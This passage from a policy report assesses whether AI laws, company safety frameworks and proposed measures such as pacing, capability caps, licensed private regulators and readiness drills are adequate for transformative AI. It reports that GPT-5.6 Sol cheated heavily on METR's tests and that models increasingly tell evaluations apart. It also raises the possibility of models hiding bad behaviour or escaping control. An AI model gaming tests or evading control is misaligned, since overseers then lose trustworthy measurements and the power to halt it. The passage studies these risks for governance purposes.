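Assessors will also struggle to see how staff behave when a rule is inconvenient. Zvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* reports that David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in 2026 and argued that people need to look beyond specific rules and laws to the companies' culture. This is one former employee's judgement, but OpenAI's framework had the second-highest score of the twelve, and the scoring would not have captured his complaint. Confidential staff interviews and records of launches that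 a safety team tried to delay could reveal some of this behaviour.

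## Whether these practices and measures are adequate for transformative AI

A developer could keep every commitment in its safety framework and a country could enforce all its AI laws, yet both could still be unprepared for transformative AI. Most of these commitments and laws address specific dangerous capabilities or products. Transformative AI, with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution, would also change who does research, how quickly research advances and who holds power.

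### What transformative AI would demand

Developers use their best models themselves before they sell them. Unreleased models caused the doubled pace of progress that METR found at Anthropic, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, and the company finished training three of them between July and October. A rule that takes effect on release would not cover any of the three, so governments would need some control over internal deployment.

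They would also need a plan for AI that speeds up AI research, because each better model could help build the next one sooner and leave less time to test it. METR was confident that Anthropic's acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, so a regulator who watched only for larger training runs would not have noticed it.

A warning is useful only if someone can act on it. An official needs the legal power to stop a company from training a model or using it, even internally, and a way to confirm that the company has stopped. The official may also have to act before anyone is hurt. Aviation regulators learn from crashes, but nobody can undo an engineered pandemic or recall a model that has spread copies of itself around the world.

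A government that halts its own developers will want to know whether rival states have halted theirs. Without verification, each side has a reason to continue in case the other does.

The need to limit concentrated power follows from the jobs test in Karnofsky's definition. Rulers and company owners depend on soldiers, officials and employees, who can refuse an order. If AI could do most paid work, whoever controlled it would need far fewer of these people. Making models more obedient to their developers would not solve this problem and could make it worse.

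The table compares these six demands with the laws, company frameworks and country scores covered in earlier sections.

| Demand | Laws | Company frameworks | Country indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over internal deployment | Confidential risk summaries in three American states; assessments throughout development under the EU Code; outside China's 2023 measures | Anthropic reports on some internal models; OpenAI promises safeguards during development at "Critical" | 5 of 24 countries have strong deployment controls, but a ban on one public product can help earn the rating |
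| Response to faster AI research | No duty depends on the pace of research | Anthropic and OpenAI have thresholds and judge for themselves whether a model has crossed them | None measures it directly |
| Authority to halt | The EU AI Office can order a provider to reduce a risk; the American states can fine; China can delay a public service | The company decides; Anthropic promises delay in only two situations | A procedure for suspending products earns credit |
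| Prevention of irreversible harm | The American states require no incident report for a weight theft that has injured nobody | Security for weights is common; no company states a full risk tolerance | 6 of 24 countries do well on incident reporting, which need not cover near misses |
| Verification between rival states | None | Anthropic's promises depend on evidence about rivals, but it has no agreed way to get it | 7 of 24 countries do well on cross-border warnings and exercises, which is a different skill |
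| Limits on concentrated power | The EU's broad definition of systemic risk might cover it | Not a risk category at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind | Not among the five indicators linked to catastrophe |

Current practices are strongest at providing information and much weaker at enabling action. Officials in several jurisdictions will learn something about internal models, and companies have at least written down what dangerous acceleration would look like. But no American state can order a developer to stop, and nothing in the table would let the US government check a promise made in China, or the Chinese government check one made in the United States.

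### How much changes between assessments

Illinois will require an annual audit, and signatories to the EU Code must review their frameworks at least once a year. METR's "time horizon" gives a rough idea of how much AI changes in a year. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 percent horizon as the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, at which an AI agent should succeed half the time. If the horizon doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year, which is 8 for a doubling time of four months.

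In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that the length of tasks AI agents can handle had doubled every 130.8 days since 2023. Its current estimate is 129 days, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 104 to 158 days, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. At that rate, task length grows by a factor of about 7 each year (2^(365/129)), with a range of about 5 to 11 across the interval. If agents could handle 12-hour tasks at one yearly audit, they could handle tasks of about 85 hours, roughly two working weeks, by the next.

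| Time between checks | Example | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 15 days | California's usual incident deadline | 1.08 times |
| 3 months | Default interval for summaries of internal risk in the three states | 1.6 times |
| 6 months | Longest interval between Anthropic's risk reports | 2.7 times |
| 1 year | Illinois audit; review under the EU Code | 7 times |
| 5 years | ISO's review of its standards | 18,000 times |

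Nobody should expect the trend to hold for five years. The last row shows only why a standard on a five-year timetable should not contain specific capability tests. By this measure, the incident deadlines are reasonably fast and the yearly checks are the weak point.

The arithmetic leaves out task messiness and reliability. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear instructions and automatic scoring. Most jobs are messier, and agents do worse on messy tasks. Horizons are also shorter when agents must succeed more often. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of about 17 hours at 50 percent success but only about 3 hours at 80 percent.

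METR's time-horizon measurements are also becoming less reliable. METR calls results above 16 hours unreliable, and Metavert reports that only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people that long. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated so often that its measured horizon depended on how METR counted the cheating. The horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of these figures robust. It concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied.

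Even a perfect measurement would not show how much more dangerous a model had become. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that no measure of AI ability has units of constant size, as a thermometer does. A horizon seven times as long could therefore mean a small increase in danger or a very large one.

The doubling time may not be constant either. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability, and METR's current fit does not include the internal models behind Anthropic's recent acceleration. These problems make the factor of seven uncertain, but they do not strengthen the case for yearly checks. A developer or regulator could avoid much of the uncertainty by requiring a new assessment for each substantially more capable model, regardless of the date.

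### How soon transformative AI might arrive

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks there is very little time. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecasts that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately and substantially slows development. The term refers to AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The update also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028.

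METR's findings at Anthropic were their biggest reason. From these they inferred that AI was speeding up progress there by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, their most aggressive model had given less than a 4 percent chance of such a speedup by November. Simple extrapolations of several trends gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Their full model gave a median of February 2027 when they restricted it to histories that matched the 1.7 figure, and later dates when they also required it to match slower progress in May.

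These methods are less independent than they look, because several use data from a single company and Anthropic redacted much of METR's report. Some also use employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic staff with access to the best internal model said AI made them about 12 times as productive, yet the company's overall progress had only doubled. Either the staff were exaggerating or something other than their productivity was holding progress back.

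The group's forecasts have also changed quickly. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines. The much larger change in November came less than three months later.

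Zvi is more cautious in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, putting the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. Zvi would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, even if nobody slowed development. The post warns that a plan that fails if the crucial events come later is also a bad plan. It also reports that Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI from human feedback, thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months at the current pace. OpenAI aims to build a model that can advance research on deep learning and alignment by March 2028, according to The Indian Express.

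The forecasts concern different events. A company could automate its research in 2027 while most people kept their jobs for years, and historians might date the transformation much later. The automation of research matters more for governance because it could sharply reduce the time available for everything else.

If the AI Futures Project's forecast is right, present arrangements are inadequate. New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and the first audits in Illinois start a year later, possibly after the AI they are meant to help control has arrived. Only measures that governments and companies could take within months would make much difference. If transformative AI does not arrive until around 2040, Illinois could complete about a dozen annual audits first, and legislators could close most of the gaps in the table as they found them.

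A government can act without first deciding which forecast is right. Even a 10 percent chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028 would justify preparation that causes little disruption, such as a law that lets an official halt a dangerous internal model. It would be a much weaker reason to accept the disruption of pausing the whole industry now.

### Strengthening present practice

The most cautious proposal is to keep adding to existing governance. In June 2026, Amodei said that Anthropic had supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, but that the risks had since become clear enough to justify binding rules, including mandatory technical tests.

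Strengthening the rules gradually has advantages. California already has legal definitions that other states have copied and an office that receives incident reports. It could add thefts of model weights and near misses to its reporting rules by amending a few sentences. A legislature could then ask auditors to judge whether a company's framework is good, as well as whether the company followed it, and later give a regulator the power to stop a model. Nobody yet knows which safeguards work best, so it helps that each step would produce evidence about the next and that a mistake in one would be fairly easy to reverse.

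But the method needs enough time between steps. About two years passed between Anthropic's first framework in 2023 and California's law. At METR's current estimate, time horizons grow about fiftyfold in two years. Legislatures can act faster after a disaster, but by then the harm may be irreversible.

### Pacing or capping capability

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that better safeguards were no longer enough and that companies should slow the rate at which they improve their models. The two reasons were the growing use of AI to build its successors and the break-in at Hugging Face. According to *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express, Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months, misaligned agents might be able to build lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

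The argument for slowing down is that safety research needs time more than it needs bigger models. Amodei thinks current models could still teach researchers a great deal about how to build AI well. An extra year or two of such work before models reach critical abilities could, on this view, greatly reduce the risk. Amodei does not want to stop training altogether. The plan has three steps:

- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's, and check whether staff actually follow the safety practices the company describes.
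- Companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law stands in the way.
- Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states where they can verify compliance.

In November, Amodei also proposed a law. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that public agencies or licensed third parties would test models and could block their training or deployment. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor. That wait could have more than doubled the time between Anthropic's three recent internal models if each had triggered it. But the rule's effect would depend on the definition of "much more capable", since a company could avoid the wait by improving its models in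 many small steps.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. They argue that even an AI whose goals match people's could escape human control if people could no longer understand it. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* explains that the limits would rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve, and that a developer would have to show its safeguards were sufficient before passing each one. The first limit would concern whether people can still monitor what a model does. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI says its pause in September put it at a competitive disadvantage, which common limits would avoid.

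OpenAI wants to set the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model always assigns a probability of one in four to the correct next token (a piece of text), its perplexity is 4. A lower perplexity means better predictions. The measure is precise and takes little compute, and researchers can calculate it without asking a model to do anything dangerous.

Comparing companies is harder. Suppose two models give the same passage the same overall probability, 1 in 2²⁰⁰, but one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 80. Their perplexities are 2^(200/100) = 4 and 2^(200/80) ≈ 5.7, even though they predict the passage equally well. Measuring by letter instead of by token would fix this, but perplexity would still not capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, a limitation that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes.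 Diario TI adds that OpenAI's figures come from internal code, so outsiders cannot check them.

Pachocki concedes a gap that could defeat the purpose of a cap. Reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful results, can make a model far better at long tasks without improving its prediction of text, so a developer could stay under the cap while its models became more dangerous. Perplexity could still be useful as one measure among several, as OpenAI proposes. Amodei welcomed it as a step towards a common measure of capability, according to Diario TI.

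The two plans differ most on who decides. Amodei wants decisions made by law, while Altman and Brockman rely on agreement between companies. Diario TI notes that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it.

Politics may stop both. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis supported Amodei's essay but that President Trump rejected a slowdown. China's *Global Times* called it an attempt to hold back China's AI development. Musk also qualified his support. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new abilities from the public. Withholding them would protect people from misuse of the newest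 models, but it would widen the gap between what companies have and what outsiders can see.

### Licensing private regulators

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) doubts that an ordinary government agency could keep up with frontier AI. Companies update their models almost weekly, and a threshold that marks the frontier today will later cover much smaller developers. Ball proposes that government instead authorise and oversee several private bodies, each with its own standards and methods. A developer that chose to be certified by one of them would gain protection from tort claims (lawsuits for damages) when customers misuse its models.

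The main attraction is competition between certifying bodies. If one body found a better way to test agents, others could copy it, and legislators would not have to guess in advance which method would work. Because certification would apply to companies instead of individual models, the same review would also cover internal models, staff practices and security. Few of the other proposals cover internal deployment as easily.

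Protection from lawsuits is a better incentive for addressing some risks than others. A company that sells a chatbot to millions of people has a strong reason to want protection from lawsuits over misuse, but this matters little for its best model if it keeps that model for its own research, because no customers can misuse it. Developers may also prefer the most lenient body. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and many of the highest ratings proved badly wrong. Ball proposes safeguards against such a race to the bottom, and the government's willingness to withdraw a body's authorisation would probably matter most.

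Ball designed the scheme for the transition to advanced AI and thinks a different one may be needed afterwards. His scheme would not help with verification between states, and it would leave the government dependent on private bodies for much of its knowledge.

### Copying financial early-warning systems

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) makes a proposal that also draws on the 2008 financial crisis. Before the crisis, bank regulators looked mainly at individual banks and missed dangers growing across the whole system. Mehta thinks AI governance is now making the same mistake. For example, a trick that breaks one company's agents may work on similar agents elsewhere before any company has finished its own review.

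Mehta's system covers models that developers use internally. Company testers, outside researchers and government evaluators would report dangerous abilities, security breaches and signs of lost control to a government coordinator. The coordinator would pass each report to a group of specialists with a response plan ready. Safeguards would also tighten automatically according to three measures, the first of which estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do:

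effective compute at risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely used systems in the industry. A model with 100 units of compute, autonomy of 0.8 and reach of 0.05 would score 100 × 0.8 × 0.05 = 4. If the company connected it to ten times as many systems, the score would rise to 40 and the company would need stronger safeguards, such as tighter network isolation or an independent audit.

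The second measure counts hours of adversarial testing, giving more weight to testers who are more independent and to those who have more access to the model. With Mehta's illustrative weights, 500 hours by fully independent experts who can only send the model questions would count as 500 × 1.0 × 0.2 = 100 hours. The same experts with full access to the model's internals would be credited with all 500. Companies would therefore have a reason to give outside testers more access. The third measure scores how consistently a model behaves safely under pressure.

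The design responds to speed better than most alternatives. Safeguards would tighten when capability grew unusually fast across the industry, over periods of weeks to a few quarters, and a dangerous test result could trigger them immediately. Mehta also takes a useful political lesson from banking, where an international committee sets standards and each country's regulator applies them, without a world regulator.

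But the main formula could underrate the most important internal models. A model that only does AI research may have few users and connections, and therefore low reach. Mehta sets a small minimum for very capable models, but it would be better to count every future model that such a model helps train as part of its reach. Because the scores are relative, autonomy scores would also stay the same if every company's agents became twice as autonomous in the same year, although the danger would have grown. Mehta's additional triggers from tests and benchmarks would have to detect the increase.

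Bank regulators can also check their formulas against long records of losses, which AI regulators lack. Mehta proposes starting with a voluntary pilot because neither of the two American agencies suggested for the job can require reports.

### AI as a normal technology

All these proposals expect danger to come mainly from the most capable AI systems. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagree in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They use "normal" to mean that people will remain able to shape AI and that its largest effects will take decades. The term doesn't imply that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

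Their main argument is that a new ability affects society only through diffusion, as companies build products with it and other organisations change how they work. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners first had to redesign their buildings and production lines around it. Hospitals, banks and power companies have good reasons to adopt AI slowly, and regulators can slow them further where mistakes would be dangerous. Society could therefore change gradually even if a laboratory makes a sudden advance.

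They also think that limits on who may develop AI can do harm. If only a few companies may build powerful models, those companies gain power, and a flaw in one widely used model can affect everyone. Resilience means the ability to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source. Better defences against cyberattacks and stronger controls on dangerous biological materials would help whether AI advances slowly or quickly, and even if attackers do not use it. A government that is unsure about the future should prefer measures like these to drastic ones that make sense only if superintelligence is near.

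The gap between the productivity that Anthropic's staff report and the company's actual progress gives some support to their view, since it suggests that bottlenecks remain even where people adopt AI fastest. Internal deployment is the greatest difficulty for the view, because an AI company can use a new model to build the next one without waiting for hospitals or banks to change. The Indian Express reports that METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop further progress. Resilience also helps less against harm that is too large to recover from.

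### Speed, tests and verification

Much of the disagreement comes from different expectations about how fast AI will progress. If the most important changes take decades, gradual lawmaking and resilience can deal with most problems as they appear. If AI could replace human AI researchers within a year, someone has to be able to slow or stop AI development before the next legislative session. Financial-style triggers are a middle option because they impose few restrictions while progress is slow and more if it speeds up.

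Caps and triggers both depend on tests of what a model can do, and the results for GPT-5.6 Sol show how unreliable those tests can be. METR was somewhat reassured that the model's cheating was easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. METR might worry more if later models seemed much better behaved, since they might only have learned to hide bad behaviour. METR's *Notes* reports that recent models are increasingly able to tell alignment tests from capability tests. If tests continue to become less reliable, a regulator has more reason to use limits that do not depend on them, such as restrictions on what an internal model can connect to. Resilience also becomes more attractive, because it does not require anyone to predict which model will be dangerous.

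If neither side can verify that the other is slowing down, the leader can slow down only for as long as its lead lasts. Suppose American developers are nine months ahead of their Chinese rivals. Slowing down alone would gain them at most nine months before they lost their lead, which is less than the year or two Amodei hopes for. He therefore also wants stricter export controls on advanced chips and better protection against model theft. An agreement could provide more time, but only if each side could verify that the other was complying.

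Inspectors could probably find a very large training run, because it needs so many chips and so much electricity. They would have much more trouble finding progress like that METR saw at Anthropic, which did not come from faster growth in computing. A treaty that counted chips would therefore slow one source of progress but largely miss another. Evaluators inside the companies could see both, but it is hard to imagine China or the United States giving the other's inspectors the access of an employee. For now, verified restraint looks more realistic among companies in one country than between rival states.

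### A readiness test for transformative AI

Existing readiness scores mostly count documents and past actions. A measure for transformative AI should require officials and companies to show what they can do within a set time. Mehta also plans to test the proposed warning system with exercises. The table gives one possible drill for each demand, with illustrative time limits.

| Demand | Drill | Minimum result |
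|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | Inspectors arrive unannounced and ask which models staff are using | They identify the most capable model and its uses within 48 hours |
| Faster AI research | Two teams separately estimate the pace of progress from the same company records | They agree on whether it has crossed the threshold |
| Authority to halt | A regulator orders a company to stop using an internal model | Every copy stops within 24 hours, including those on rented computers |
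| Irreversible harm | A company pretends that someone has stolen its weights but harmed nobody | The regulator and other developers receive a warning within 24 hours |
| Rival states | One country hides a training run and another's inspectors look for it | They find most hidden runs and raise few false alarms |
| Concentrated power | A chief executive or minister gives a mock order to use a model secretly against opponents | At least two people who do not answer to that person see the order and can block it |

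A country would pass only if it met all six minimum conditions. Suppose Arvia, one of the invented countries from the first section, passes every drill except the order to halt. It would average five out of six, or 83 percent, but if a model escaped control, its officials could not halt it. The overall result should therefore be "not ready", reported with the six separate results so that officials know what to fix.

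Timing each step of a drill is more informative than recording only whether the drill passed or failed. In Arvia's failed drill, the company takes three days to report the problem, officials take five to agree that it is serious, lawyers take four to prepare an order, and engineers take one to shut the model down, for a total of 13 days. A 24-hour reporting deadline would save two days. Preparing the order in advance could save nearly four, and a standing team of experts might save even more. A legislature that looked only at the text of its laws would probably have shortened the reporting deadline first.

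Drill results should also expire. Time horizons now double about every four months, so a country that passed a drill four months ago showed it could respond to agents with about half the time horizon of the newest ones. Running all six drills that often would be expensive, so a country might repeat the drill on ordering a halt every four months and the others yearly or whenever a company builds a substantially more capable model.

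A readiness test would also need its drills run by assessors with a legal right to enter facilities, see records and publish whether a country or company passed. By contrast, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the legal right to block some of METR's conclusions. OpenAI did not change those conclusions, but METR warned the public not to treat the arrangement as formal oversight.

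Drills also have limits, because staff who know that an order is mock may obey it more readily than a real order that would cost their company billions. A model might also behave differently if it recognised the drill. Passing all six drills would therefore not prove that a country was ready for transformative AI, but failing any of them would be good evidence that it was not.
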